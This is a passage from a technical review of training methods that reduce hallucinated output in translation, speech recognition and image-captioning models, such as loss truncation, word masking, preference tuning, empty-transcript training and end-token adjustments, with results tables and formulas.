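| 10% | 34.9 | 33.2 | 33.3 |
| 20% | 33.2 | 32.5 | 33.8 |
| 30% | 30.6 | 31.5 | 33.3 |
| 40% | 31.0 | 31.4 | 33.1 |
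| 50% | 28.6 | 29.4 | 32.4 |

With the most noise, error-norm truncation recovered almost half of the score lost to noise, but at 10% noise both kinds of truncation did worse than ordinary training. The scores do not fall steadily as noise increases, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Methods that look for improbable words would miss most of a copied target. Ott and colleagues found that after three copied words a model continued the copy with near certainty, so the later words would have both a low loss and a low norm, and only the first few would stand out. Dropping those first words may be enough, since a model that never learns to start a copy will rarely continue one.

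On ordinary web data in eight languages, truncation changed the average score only slightly. The score was 30.1 with standard training, 29.9 with loss truncation and 30.6 with the better version of error-norm truncation.

### Masking only the unsupported words

Zhou and colleagues use a separate detector to decide which target words to ignore. To train this detector, they removed words from correct translations and had the language model BART fill the gaps without seeing the source. They labelled the words BART changed as unsupported, and trained a multilingual model to recognise such words from the source and the altered translation.

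The translation model then trains on the whole target, but with no loss on the words that the detector marks. If m_k is 1 for a marked word and 0 otherwise, the loss is

$$-\sum_k (1-m_k)\,\log P(y_k \mid y_{<k},\, x)$$

The marked words stay in the target as context for the words after them. Deleting them worked less well, probably because it left too many ungrammatical sentences.

Zhou and colleagues first tested this on targets written by a model. Their Chinese–English teacher had seen only 870 sentence pairs from patents, and it translated 2.9 million patent sentences to train a student. Ordinary training on these translations gave 19.3 BLEU, and the detector marked 10.0% of the student's output words as hallucinated. Dropping whole sentences with high loss gave 19.9 BLEU and a rate of 8.3%, while masking words gave 20.3 BLEU and 6.4%. These rates favour the masked student, because the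 same kind of detector chose which words to mask. The detector was also less accurate on the output of a stronger translation model, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 42 out of 100, compared with 66 for the weaker one.

The second test used noisy web pairs in Nepali and Sinhala. The researchers ranked the pairs with the best filter from a 2019 competition and trained on increasingly large selections. With 10 million English words of Sinhala–English data, the unmasked model failed completely, scoring 0.14 BLEU, while the masked one scored 5.18. In Nepali, both models got much worse once the selection exceeded two million words. Zhou and colleagues suspect that many of the added pairs contained neither Nepali nor English. Masking can't help with such pairs because it relies on part of the target being correct.

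### Correcting the target with the model's own prediction

Meng and colleagues argue that truncation throws away useful words and starts too early, before the model's judgement is reliable. Their self-correction method instead replaces the target at each position with a mixture:

$$\bar q = (1-\lambda)\,q + \lambda\,p$$

Here q gives the reference word a probability of 1, and p is the model's own prediction. The weight λ grows with the model's confidence and with training time:

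$$\lambda = \bigl(1-H(p)\bigr)\cdot\frac{1}{1+\exp\bigl(\beta\,(t/T+\alpha)\bigr)}, \qquad \alpha=-0.6,\;\; \beta=-6$$

H is the entropy of the prediction, which is low when the model is confident, and t/T is the fraction of training completed. The time factor is 0.03 at the start, 0.14 after 30% of training, 0.5 after 60% and 0.86 after 90%.

In the ParaCrawl pair about causes of death, the Dutch target has *Jacht* ("hunting") where the English source has "Alcohol poisoning". If the model gives a probability of 90% to *alcoholvergiftiging*, the correct word, and 1% each to *Jacht* and nine others, the entropy H is about 0.05, on a scale where a uniform guess over 32,000 tokens has an entropy of 1.

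After 30% of training, λ is 0.95 × 0.14, or about 0.13. The new target still gives 87% to *Jacht* and only 12% to the correct word. After 90% of training, λ is about 0.81, and the balance has shifted:

$$\bar q(\textit{Jacht}) = 0.19 + 0.81\times 0.01 \approx 0.20, \qquad \bar q(\textit{alcoholvergiftiging}) = 0.81\times 0.90 \approx 0.73$$

The mixture corrects less than it seems to. If training treats the new target as fixed during each update, the gradient of the loss for the scores behind the prediction is

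$$p-\bar q = (1-\lambda)(p-q)$$

This is the ordinary gradient multiplied by 1 − λ. Mixing alone therefore discounts the reference word, like a soft form of truncation, and the model learns nothing from its own prediction.

Meng and colleagues also sharpen the prediction before mixing it in, and this step does pull the model towards its most probable word. At a fixed temperature of 0.5, sharpening squares the probabilities and rescales them, which raises the 90% in the example to 99.9%. In their main version, the temperature falls as training proceeds.

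They tested the method in the same German–English trial as the filters, with noisy pairs in place of some clean ones. The last column of the table shows the score without the noisy pairs.

| Noise in the training data | Ordinary training | Loss truncation | Error-norm truncation | Self-correction | Clean pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned (chosen by LASER), 10% | 33.0 | 33.1 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 33.3 |
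| Misaligned (chosen by LASER), 30% | 31.7 | 31.4 | 31.9 | 32.3 | 32.7 |
| Misaligned (chosen by LASER), 50% | 30.5 | 30.7 | 31.0 | 31.4 | 32.0 |
| Misaligned (chosen by COMET), 10% | 33.1 | 33.0 | 32.9 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Misaligned (chosen by COMET), 30% | 32.0 | 31.2 | 31.8 | 32.5 | 32.7 |
| Misaligned (chosen by COMET), 50% | 30.0 | 29.8 | 29.9 | 30.6 | 32.0 |
| Raw web text, 10% | 33.0 | 33.0 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 33.3 |
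| Raw web text, 30% | 31.5 | 31.8 | 31.6 | 31.9 | 32.7 |
| Raw web text, 50% | 29.6 | 29.9 | 30.0 | 30.4 | 32.0 |

Self-correction beat ordinary training and both kinds of truncation in every comparison. With half the data noisy, it recovered 30% to 60% of the performance lost to noise. At 10% noise, it twice exceeded the supposed upper limit, which suggests it has some benefit beyond removing noise.

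The comparison may underestimate truncation, because Meng and colleagues limited it to dropping at most 20% of the data and started it after 1,500 steps of a run of up to 500,000. They also checked where the gain from self-correction came from by having the models translate 1,000 misaligned and 1,000 clean sources from the training data. Self-correction improved the translations of the misaligned sources by up to 1.5 BLEU and hardly changed those of the clean ones.

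### Web data and small languages

Meng and colleagues then trained on unaltered data from ParaCrawl and CCAligned. The misalignment rates in the table come from the audit by Kreutzer and colleagues.

| From English into | Training pairs | Misaligned | Ordinary training | Loss truncation | Error-norm truncation | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 5 million | 10% | 41.1 | 41.2 | 41.3 | 42.3 |
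| Turkish | 5 million | 44% | 23.5 | 23.8 | 23.9 | 24.2 |
| Spanish | 5 million | 22% | 21.6 | 21.9 | 22.0 | 22.8 |
| Belarusian | 1.1 million | 10% | 9.9 | 9.8 | 10.0 | 10.5 |
| Sinhala | 210,000 | 62% | 7.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| Swahili | 130,000 | 11% | 13.0 | 12.5 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| Khmer | 60,000 | 18% | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

Truncation helped a little on the three large datasets, but both versions lowered the Sinhala score by a full point. Loss truncation also lowered the Swahili and Khmer scores. Filtering out the worst fifth of the pairs with LASER or COMET lowered the scores for all three languages.

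The largest gain from self-correction, 2.1 points, was for Swahili, where only 11% of the pairs were misaligned. Sinhala had the most misalignment and gained 0.8. If the method worked only by countering noise, Sinhala should have gained more than Swahili. The method may also reduce overfitting, which is a greater risk with small datasets, but Meng and colleagues did not test this. They did not count hallucinations either. A system with a score of 5 or 8 still translates very badly.

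### Rare but correct words

Truncation and self-correction both discount words to which the model assigns low probability, and some of those words are correct. Meng and colleagues labelled about 2,000 target words by hand. The average error norm was 1.13 for misaligned words, 0.32 for correct words in misaligned sentences and 0.37 for words in clean sentences. But some correct words in clean sentences, including "contest", "closely" and "developments", had norms above 1.35, which means the model gave more than 80% probability to a single other word.

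This probably explains the failures in small languages. Many correct words appear only once or twice in a training set of 60,000 pairs, so dropping them removes the only examples the model could learn from. The correct pair with the repeated "gobble" would be an obvious candidate for removal.

Noise that follows a pattern causes the opposite problem, because the model learns to predict it. In the earlier example, 60% of the silent clips have the same sign-off as their transcript and the rest have blank transcripts. The trained model has a loss of 0.51 on the sign-off and 0.92 on the blank transcript, so loss truncation would drop the blank ones first. Self-correction with a temperature of 0.5 would sharpen the predicted probability of the sign-off from 60% to 69% and push the model further towards it. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained with their method could learn from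 the noise early in training.

A better test would check whether the source makes a word more probable. A rare name may have a high loss even with the source, but its loss should be much higher without it. An invented date should be about equally improbable with or without the source.

### Telling the model how well each pair matches

*Controlled Hallucinations* (Filippova, 2020) uses this comparison to label pairs instead of discounting them. The task was to write the first sentence of a biography from a table of facts, with training sentences from Wikipedia. An earlier study had found that 62% of such sentences contain information missing from the table.

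The method trains one model on the tables and sentences together and another on the sentences alone. It then counts the words in a sentence that the first model predicted wrongly and to which the second gave a higher probability than the first did, and divides by the length of the sentence. If the table gives a person's profession but not their nationality, "french" in "is a french writer" would count, because the first model would predict "writer" at that point.

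The training pairs are split by score into five equal groups, and each input includes a tag for its pair's group. The model therefore learns what well-matched and badly matched sentences look like. When the model is used, it always receives the tag for the best-matched group.

Human raters judged 200 outputs from each system. The share of fully faithful sentences rose from 51% to 66%, while the number of facts from the table stayed at 4.5 per sentence. A simpler label, the share of target words missing from the table, gave 76% faithful sentences but slightly fewer facts. BLEU fell from 41.0 to about 36 with either label, as one might expect when the reference sentences contain unsupported facts.

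A model trained on only the cleanest fifth of the data, as measured by the simpler label, had a BLEU score of 31.9, and its outputs covered less of the table. The badly matched sentences were therefore useful as long as they were labeled. But even with the labels, between a quarter and a third of the outputs were not fully faithful.

In *Beyond Noise*, Briakou and Carpuat (2021) applied labels to translation, using English–French sentence pairs from WikiMatrix that differ in a few words. They compared a single tag for each pair with a label for every word. With word labels, the model also predicts whether each target word matches the source. When the trained model is used to translate, every source word gets the label "equivalent". The table gives BLEU scores on translated talks, averaged over three runs.

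| Training data | Labels | French to English | English to French |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 million equivalent pairs | None | 32.9 | 33.5 |
| The same, plus 0.93 million divergent pairs | None | 31.4 | 29.5 |
| The same, plus 0.93 million divergent pairs | One per pair | 32.0 | 31.4 |
| The same, plus 0.93 million divergent pairs | One per word | 32.6 | 31.6 |

Word labels recovered much of the loss, although the classifier that supplied them had an F1 score of only 45. Removing the divergent pairs worked at least as well on the talks. The labels had a clearer advantage on medical text, where adding a moderate number of labelled divergent pairs gave better scores than using the equivalent pairs alone, probably because the extra pairs covered more vocabulary.

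Word labels also reduced repetition. When divergent pairs made up 55% of the data, training without labels almost doubled the share of outputs with repetitive loops, and adding labels consistently lowered that share. With fewer divergent pairs, models trained with labels sometimes produced loops only half as often as the model trained on equivalent pairs. This is one of the few measurements of ungrounded output in trials of these methods.

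*Noise-aware Learning from Web-crawled Image-Text Data for Image Captioning* (2022) applies the same idea to web images. During training, the captioner receives a score for how well each text matches its image, and when captioning new images it receives a high score. Such scores can only be as accurate as the model that assigns them, and CLIP, the usual choice, often misses a single wrong detail.

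### Speech and vision-language models

These methods have had few tests in speech recognition, where the best-developed approaches use a different mechanism. Bataev (2025), in *RNN-Transducer-based Losses for Speech Recognition on Noisy Targets*, reviews several that build on connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a loss common in encoder-only recognisers. CTC adds up the probabilities of all the ways to line up a transcript with the audio. One variant puts wildcards between the words, so the alignment can account for speech that the transcript leaves out. Another lets the alignment skip a transcript word with a penalty, which would suit subtitle credits that nobody speaks.

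A version that combines both made it possible to train on raw audiobook recordings with faulty text. The resulting model had a word error rate of 12.5% on difficult LibriSpeech recordings, compared with 8.2% after training on the carefully filtered version of the data, so the more tolerant loss was not a substitute for filtering.

Bataev developed similar losses for transducers, recognisers that also use the earlier words to predict the next one, and tested them on LibriSpeech transcripts with artificial errors. A wrong word in the transcript is harder to discount in a transducer because it also becomes context for later predictions, even if the loss skips it. Masking words in translation has the same limitation. *Token-Weighted RNN-T for Learning from Flawed Data* (2024) gives each word of a flawed transcript its own weight in a transducer's loss. Methods that skip words in an alignment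 do not transfer directly to Whisper, whose attention-based decoder has no explicit alignment to change.

For image description, Shen, Wu and Rajan (2026), in *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens*, weight each target word by how much its probability depends on the image. They compare the probability with the real image v and with a version v* that is almost entirely noise:

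$$d = \frac{p(y_k \mid y_{<k}, v) - p(y_k \mid y_{<k}, v^*)}{\max\bigl[p(y_k \mid y_{<k}, v),\; p(y_k \mid y_{<k}, v^*)\bigr]}$$

A word with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.15 has a value of 0.75, so the image supports it. If the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.5, the value is −0.6. By Filippova's reasoning, a word with a negative value is more likely to be unsupported, and training should give it less weight.

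Shen and colleagues found that giving such words more weight reduced hallucination. The share of descriptions that mentioned an absent object fell in all five combinations of model and training data, by 3.0 to 8.2 percentage points. The largest drop was from 57.0% to 48.8%. Giving more weight to the words that the image supports made models mention more of the objects present. Shen and colleagues conclude that this weighting also increases hallucination, but their figures show an increase in only two of the five cases.

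One possible explanation is that words with negative values are mostly not names of objects, so emphasising them takes weight away from object names, including those the model could guess from the rest of the sentence. The models also recognised slightly fewer real objects in four of the five cases. A score for the accuracy of all the facts in a description rose in two cases and fell slightly in three, so the benefit may be limited to objects.

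Yu and colleagues use a similar comparison for image generators, where the caption is the input. They measure how much more confident a vision-language model is in each caption word when it is given the image, and use the result to reduce the influence of words that probably describe something not in the image.

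## Trials of training against hallucinated outputs and on empty inputs

Filters and modified losses keep a model from learning bad targets. Developers can also train the model on cases where it fails, by pairing a hallucinated translation with a better translation of the same sentence, or a recording of traffic noise with an empty transcript. Such training has sharply reduced ungrounded output in translation, speech recognition and image description. It can also make a model leave out correct content, so a trial has to measure omissions as well as ungrounded output.

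### Preference tuning in translation

Preference tuning trains a model to favour the better of two outputs for the same input. In *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025) applied it to hallucination. They started with ALMA-7B-R, a version of the language model Llama 2 already tuned for translation, and created the output pairs automatically.

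They first had the model translate between two and ten million English news sentences into each of five languages. Another model, BLASER 2.0-QE, rated how close each translation was in meaning to its source, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (equivalent). The researchers turned this rating into a hallucination score:

$$\mathrm{HS}(x,y) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{BLASER}(x,y)}{5}$$

A translation counted as a hallucination if its score was at least 0.5, which means a rating of 2.5 or lower. Native speakers checked samples of these translations and found severe errors in 97% of the Chinese ones and 87% of the German ones.

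For each hallucination, the model then produced 40 new translations by random sampling, and LaBSE, the sentence-comparison model, picked the one closest to the source. If BLASER accepted that translation, it was paired with the hallucination for training. In a trial on separate sentences, this procedure found an acceptable translation for 99.6% of the hallucinations, so the model could almost always produce a better translation. Dale and colleagues had seen the same in a smaller translation model. But hallucinations were so rare that the method needed a lot of text. Ten million sentences produced only 671 pairs for German, and all five languages together produced about 16,600.

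The training loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(y^{+}\mid x)\;-\;\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{P(y^{+}\mid x)}{P(y^{-}\mid x)}\right), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here y⁺ is the good translation, y⁻ is the hallucination and β is a positive constant. The first term is the ordinary log loss on the good translation. The second, the preference term, shrinks as the good translation becomes more probable relative to the hallucination. Tang and colleagues also gave more weight to pairs with a large difference in hallucination score.

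The preference term depends only on the ratio of the good translation's probability to the hallucination's. If the good translation falls from 10% to 1% and the hallucination from 5% to 0.01%, the ratio rises from 2 to 100 and the term improves, although the model is now less likely to produce the good translation. The lost probability goes to outputs outside the training pair, which may be worse, and the first term guards against this.

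The table shows how many hallucinations the model produced with each part of the loss, in just under half a million sentences per language.

| English into | Before tuning | Good translations only | Preference term only | Both terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 202 | 216 | 10 | 7 |
| German | 47 | 124 | 5 | 1 |
| Icelandic | 384 | 441 | 72 | 37 |
| Russian | 186 | 127 | 83,836 | 2 |
| Chinese | 2,178 | 931 | 174 | 73 |
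| Average rate | 0.127% | 0.078% | 3.556% | 0.005% |

Training on the good translations alone made hallucination more common in three of the five languages, so the bad examples were necessary. The preference term alone worked well in four languages, but in Russian the model hallucinated on more than one sentence in six. This may have happened because training lowered the probability the model gave to the good translations.

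On a separate test set, training with both terms lowered the average hallucination rate by 96%, from 0.127% to 0.005%. The COMET score for translation quality fell from 81.8 to 80.8. Adding ordinary preference pairs, which compare translations for general quality, brought the score back up to 81.6 and left the hallucination rate at 0.005%. This version also lowered the average hallucination rate for Spanish, French and Italian, which the tuning had not covered, by 89%, from 0.273% to 0.030%.

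BLASER both selected the training pairs and scored the results, so the model may partly have learned to avoid what BLASER detects. When the researchers lowered the threshold for a hallucination from 0.5 to 0.4, the reduction was 75%, so some of the worst outputs may have improved without becoming good. The result is also stronger evidence about repetitive loops than about sentences detached from the source, because Chinese accounted for nearly three-quarters of the original model's hallucinations on the test set, and 86% of the Chinese ones were repetitive.

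Even so, the effect is far larger than that of minimum risk training, which removed about a fifth of the hallucinations in Wang and Sennrich's experiment. One likely reason is that Tang and colleagues searched millions of sentences for actual failures, while Wang and Sennrich's training examples probably contained few. But Wang and Sennrich also set a harder test by using text from unfamiliar fields, whereas Tang and colleagues trained and tested on news.

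*Mitigating Object and Action Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Self-Augmented Contrastive Alignment* (2025) describes a way to produce bad example captions for videos on demand. At each step, the model must choose its most probable word, excluding the objects and actions listed from the true caption. The resulting captions contain the mistakes the model is most likely to make.

### Recordings with empty transcripts

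Few speech datasets contain recordings without speech, so some developers add such recordings and pair them with empty transcripts. Canary-1B-v2's developers did this, as did Mesolitica when it adapted two versions of Whisper to Malay.

Zolkepli compared the two Malay models with three of OpenAI's. A model that never wrote anything would get a perfect score on noise, so the comparison also included 6,267 clips in which a synthetic voice speaks phrases that Whisper tends to hallucinate, such as "thank you for watching". The correct output for these clips is the spoken phrase. The first three rows of the table give the share of clips on which each model wrote words.

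| Test | Whisper large-v2 | Whisper large-v3 | Whisper turbo | Malay large-v2 | Malay turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room noise (42 clips) | 85.7% | 61.9% | 59.5% | 35.7% | 16.7% |
| Music (600 clips) | 98.7% | 97.0% | 96.7% | 69.7% | 31.0% |
| Other sounds (1,168 clips) | 98.8% | 89.9% | 80.7% | 76.0% | 9.3% |
| Spoken phrases recovered | 63.6% | 69.8% | 68.0% | 31.3% | 41.1% |
| WER, English (LibriSpeech) | 4.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 10.6% |
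| CER, typical language of 58 | 9.7% | 7.5% | 7.8% | 105.1% | 125.9% |

The Malay turbo model wrote the least for every kind of sound, but it recovered only 41.1% of the spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for Whisper large-v3 and 68.0% for Whisper turbo, the model Mesolitica started from. It also wrote nothing for 58% of the clips in another test, of repeated speech. Zolkepli concludes that the added noise taught the model to write less in general, but not to distinguish speech from noise.

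This comparison is inconclusive because Mesolitica also specialised both models in Malay, and the phrases are in 83 languages. Both models had a character error rate above 100% in the typical language. The Malay large-v2 model produced far more text from noise than the Malay turbo model, yet recovered fewer phrases. Specialisation in Malay could therefore explain much of the loss.

### The same phrases, actually spoken

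Zolkepli's main experiment gives better evidence because it changes only the training data. Zolkepli aimed to train the model on both noise with an empty transcript and real speech containing the phrases the model tends to output when given noise.

Four public lists supplied 40,891 such phrases in 100 languages. One was the list that Granary's developers use to delete bad transcripts. Most entries had occurred only once, and many were garbled. Zolkepli kept 3,882 that had occurred at least twice, converted them to audio with speech generators, and used a recogniser to reject unintelligible clips. This left 22,845 clips for training, separate from those in the test.

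The first training mix had 36,183 clips, of which 77% contained no speech and had an empty transcript. The rest was speech, with an emphasis on Malay. The second mix added the spoken phrases. Zolkepli adapted Whisper large-v3 on each mix with the same 33 settings, which made 33 pairs of runs. The settings differed in the learning rate, the layers adapted and the number of weights trained.

The table shows three of the pairs. Rank controls how many weights LoRA adds. The second column gives the share of 4,421 real recordings without speech for which the model output words.

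| Model | Words without speech | Spoken phrases recovered | WER, English | Mean CER, 58 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3, unchanged | 99.9% | 69.8% | 3.5% | 30.5% |
| Rank 16, without phrases | 97.9% | 58.5% | 3.6% | 53.7% |
| Rank 16, with phrases | 61.1% | 81.0% | 3.5% | 38.5% |
| Rank 64, without phrases | 15.0% | 51.1% | 4.1% | 68.0% |
| Rank 64, with phrases | 47.8% | 82.7% | 4.1% | 39.8% |
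| Rank 128, without phrases | 7.1% | 29.2% | 11.3% | 83.9% |
| Rank 128, with phrases | 24.1% | 81.6% | 4.7% | 46.4% |

Adding the spoken phrases made the model quieter in 31 of the 33 pairs and improved its recovery of phrases in 32. The run with the phrases was quieter in all 30 pairs where both runs kept the English word error rate at 4% or below. This is weaker evidence than 30 independent experiments would be, because all the runs started from the same model and used the same clips.

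In those 30 pairs, training without the phrases had little benefit. The models still wrote words for 80% to 98% of the recordings, and they recovered only 54% to 60% of the phrases, fewer than unchanged Whisper. The two settings that stopped this output made the model miss more speech, and at rank 128 the English error rate tripled.

Zolkepli rates the rank-64 model with the phrases as the best. It wrote words for one of the 42 room-noise clips (2.4%), down from 26 (61.9%). With so few clips, each one changes the rate by 2.4 points. The larger test is more informative, but its starting rate of 99.9% is inflated, since Zolkepli chose many of the recordings because Whisper large-v3 failed on them.

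This model also comes from one of the two pairs in which adding the phrases made the model write words for more of the recordings. Without them, it wrote words for only 15.0% of the recordings but missed almost half of the spoken phrases. Its English error rate of 4.1% is just over the limit that defines the 30 pairs. A developer who cared more about accuracy might prefer the rank-16 version, which leaves the English error rate unchanged but still writes words for 61.1% of the recordings.

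All 66 runs made Whisper worse at other languages. The mean character error rate over 58 languages rose from 30.5% to 39.8% in the rank-64 model with the phrases, and it was at least 38.1% in every run. Even unchanged Whisper has a high mean because it can hardly transcribe a few of the languages. The damage was almost invisible in English scores.

The two mixes also differ in their share of empty transcripts, which fell from 77% to 47% when Zolkepli added the phrases. If a recording could equally well be speech or noise, a model that had learned the first proportion would stay silent 77% of the time, and one that had learned the second, 47% of the time. This could explain why the models trained with the phrases recovered more speech, but not why most of them were also quieter on noise. Each run used 16,000 clips, so these models saw only about 7,600 empty transcripts, compared with 12,300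 for the others. The added speech must have helped them tell speech from noise.

Training on 22,845 clips of other phrases in the same languages might have worked as well as training on the hallucinated phrases, but the experiment had no such control. The same speech generators also produced both the training and test phrases, so some of the improvement in recovery may come from familiarity with the voices.

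When the mix included the phrases, adapting the feed-forward layers as well as the attention layers made the model quieter in all 15 comparisons, by a median of 13 points. Without the phrases, it did so in only seven. Zolkepli concludes that attention layers alone can't learn when to stop, although *Calm-Whisper* had greatly reduced hallucination by retraining only some attention heads. The two studies may disagree because they used different training data and test recordings.

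Developers couldn't have used training loss to choose the better mix. Among the LoRA runs, the median final loss was lower without the phrases (0.32) than with them (0.62), because an empty transcript is easy to predict.

Whispered speech is a harder test of the same balance, because whispers have no pitch and sound much like noise. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper-Aware LLM*, trained a recogniser on both whispers and noise. They added a module that estimates how reliable each moment of the audio is, partly from how well it can predict the pitch, and the decoder gives less weight to unreliable moments. On 1,000 clips of noise or barely audible speech, the model's hallucination rate was 4.5%, compared with 25% to 36% for four other recognisers. Its character error rate on whispered Chinese was 1.3%, compared with 4.0% for an ordinary fine-tuned version of the same base model. Xu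 and colleagues tested the module's parts only for their effect on accuracy, so it isn't clear how much of the drop in hallucination came from the module and how much from training on noise.

### Whether filtering hides the fault

Zolkepli also argues against relying on filters, such as those of Distil-Whisper and Granary, to remove Whisper's hallucinations from the training data of new recognisers. In this view, the fault remains after filtering because a new model is trained only on cases that Whisper got right and never learns that noise should have an empty transcript.

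Speech datasets usually consist of clips cut to the parts where someone speaks, which removes most of the recordings that cause ungrounded output. Zolkepli searched several collections for clips on which Whisper large-v3 repeated itself in a loop, or wrote words where a voice detector found no speech. It failed on 0.41% of clips from GigaSpeech, a collection of podcasts and YouTube speech cut in this way. On AudioSet, which also comes from YouTube but isn't cut to speech, it failed on 54.7%. A model trained only on clips like GigaSpeech's therefore gets almost no examples where the correct output is empty.

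It is less certain whether the new model inherits Whisper's fault. In the earlier example of silent clips, a filter that deletes only the false sign-offs leaves only blank transcripts, which should remove the fault. If the filter or the cutting also removes the clips with blank transcripts, the model's behaviour on silence depends on what else it takes from Whisper. Distil-Whisper reused parts of Whisper's network and learned from its token probabilities, so it could inherit behaviour that never appears in Whisper's transcripts. A model trained from scratch on only the filtered text can't inherit such behaviour that way, though it might still produce invented text for unfamiliar sounds.

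Existing student models don't settle the question. Distil-Whisper inserted fewer words than its teacher, but that comparison used recordings of speech. Zolkepli did not train any students on filtered transcripts, so the argument is plausible but hasn't been tested directly. Researchers could test it by training two models on the same filtered transcripts, adding the discarded silent clips with empty transcripts to one model's training data, and comparing the two models on noise. If the argument is right, the model trained without the silent clips should hallucinate about as much as Whisper does.

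### Captions that say more than the model can see

An image always contains something to describe, so for a captioning model, the equivalent of outputting nothing is ending the caption before adding ungrounded details. Even a correct training caption can teach the model to go on too long. If the caption mentions a small or distant object that the image encoder can't detect, the model can't connect those words to its input and can only learn to guess them, much as it would with a mismatched caption.

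Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024), in *Less is More*, looked for a way to stop a model before it produces ungrounded text. They found that LLaVA-1.5 already compared its text with the image when deciding whether to end a caption. The end token became more probable when they obscured the image with noise, and less probable when they added a second image or hid part of the text written so far.

Ordinary training can weaken this ability. Suppose that after a full stop the model gives the end token a probability of 60% and the word "the" 20%, but the training caption continues with "the". The loss then pushes the end token down, even if the model has already described everything it can make out. Yue and colleagues therefore leave the end token out of the calculation wherever the training caption continues:

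$$P^{*}(y) = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{j \neq \text{end}} e^{z_j}}$$

where z_j is the model's score for token j. In the example, the probability of "the" becomes 0.2/0.4, or 50%, and the score of the end token doesn't change. Where the caption does end, the loss is the usual one.

A test on 500 images compared the objects in each caption with those in the image. The share of captions with at least one invented object fell from 50.0% to 36.8%, while the share of real objects that the captions mentioned fell only from 77.1% to 74.3%. The captions also shrank from 101 to 76 words on average, which leaves less room for mistakes, but cutting the original captions short either removed fewer invented objects or lost more real ones. Further training on the same data with the ordinary loss made no lasting difference.

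Yue and colleagues also used the idea to filter data, scoring each training example by how strongly it would discourage the model from ending a caption. In an older LLaVA model, removing the highest-scoring 20% lowered the share of captions with invented objects from 35.4% to 27.0%, though the captions also mentioned fewer real objects. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% raised the share to 46.6% and nearly doubled output length, although the average length of the training texts hardly changed.

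Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva (2025), in *The Devil is in the EOS*, ran the reverse experiment, training captioners that normally write about ten words to make the end token less probable. One version of the captioner BLIP-2 then wrote 44 words on average and mentioned 60.8% of the objects in the reference captions, up from 43.8%. The share of mentioned objects that were absent from the references rose from 2.4% to 7.3%, though the references were short, so some of those objects may have been in the image.

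Another option is to simplify the training captions. Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Visual Gap*, asked a model questions about each image and removed the details it often got wrong. If it couldn't count three limousines, for example, the caption mentioned only "vehicles". Human judges found that the share of false statements in LLaVA-7B's captions fell from 33.4% to 17.1%. But the captions covered only 31.8% of the details in the reference descriptions, down from 48.1%.

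Most of this improvement apparently came from removing details, whichever they were. By an automatic measure, the share of false statements was 47.2% with the original captions, 33.7% after removing details the model couldn't see, and 34.7% after removing details at random. The results therefore only weakly support the idea that unseen details are the main cause.

Newer training methods try to reduce inventions without losing real content. Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, had a captioner write descriptions and rewarded it according to the objects it named. A reward that counts only mistakes would favour captions that name hardly anything. They therefore combined precision, the share of named objects that are in the image, with recall, the share of objects in the image that the caption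 names:

$$\text{reward} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

For an image of ten objects, a caption that names eight of them and invents two has a precision and a recall of 0.8, so its reward is 0.8. A caption that names one real object and nothing else has perfect precision but a recall of 0.1, so its reward is 0.18. Nguyen and colleagues also penalised the model for moving too far from its original word probabilities, so that it would keep writing proper sentences.

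With this reward, the share of InstructBLIP's captions that contained an invented object fell from 59.1% to 17.8%, while its coverage of real objects fell only from 71.3% to 70.2%. Prompts designed to discourage hallucination lowered the share only to 45.1%, and coverage fell to 63.1%. The reward's improvement is much larger than that of Yue and colleagues, but the models differ, and Nguyen and colleagues trained theirs on nearly the same measure they tested it on. That measure covers only objects, so the captions could still contain wrong colours, actions or numbers.

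Training a model to stop can also make its output too short. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Matter Equally*, tested such training on chest X-ray reports, where text that runs on may describe findings that the image doesn't show. In one dataset, giving the end token five times its normal weight lowered the share of reports that were too long from 82.9% to 31.8%, but raised the share that were too short from 9.1% to 44.8%. In another dataset, where most reports had been too short, the same change made them longer. Wu and colleagues measured length and agreement with reference reports, but not hallucination.

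Any of these models can avoid inventions most easily by writing less, and training that penalises only inventions rewards this. Training therefore has to combine examples where the model should output nothing with examples where it should produce output. Tests of hallucination also need examples that call for output, or the best score may go to a model that misses half of what people say. It is still unclear whether the spoken examples need to resemble the model's own hallucinations, as Zolkepli's phrases did.
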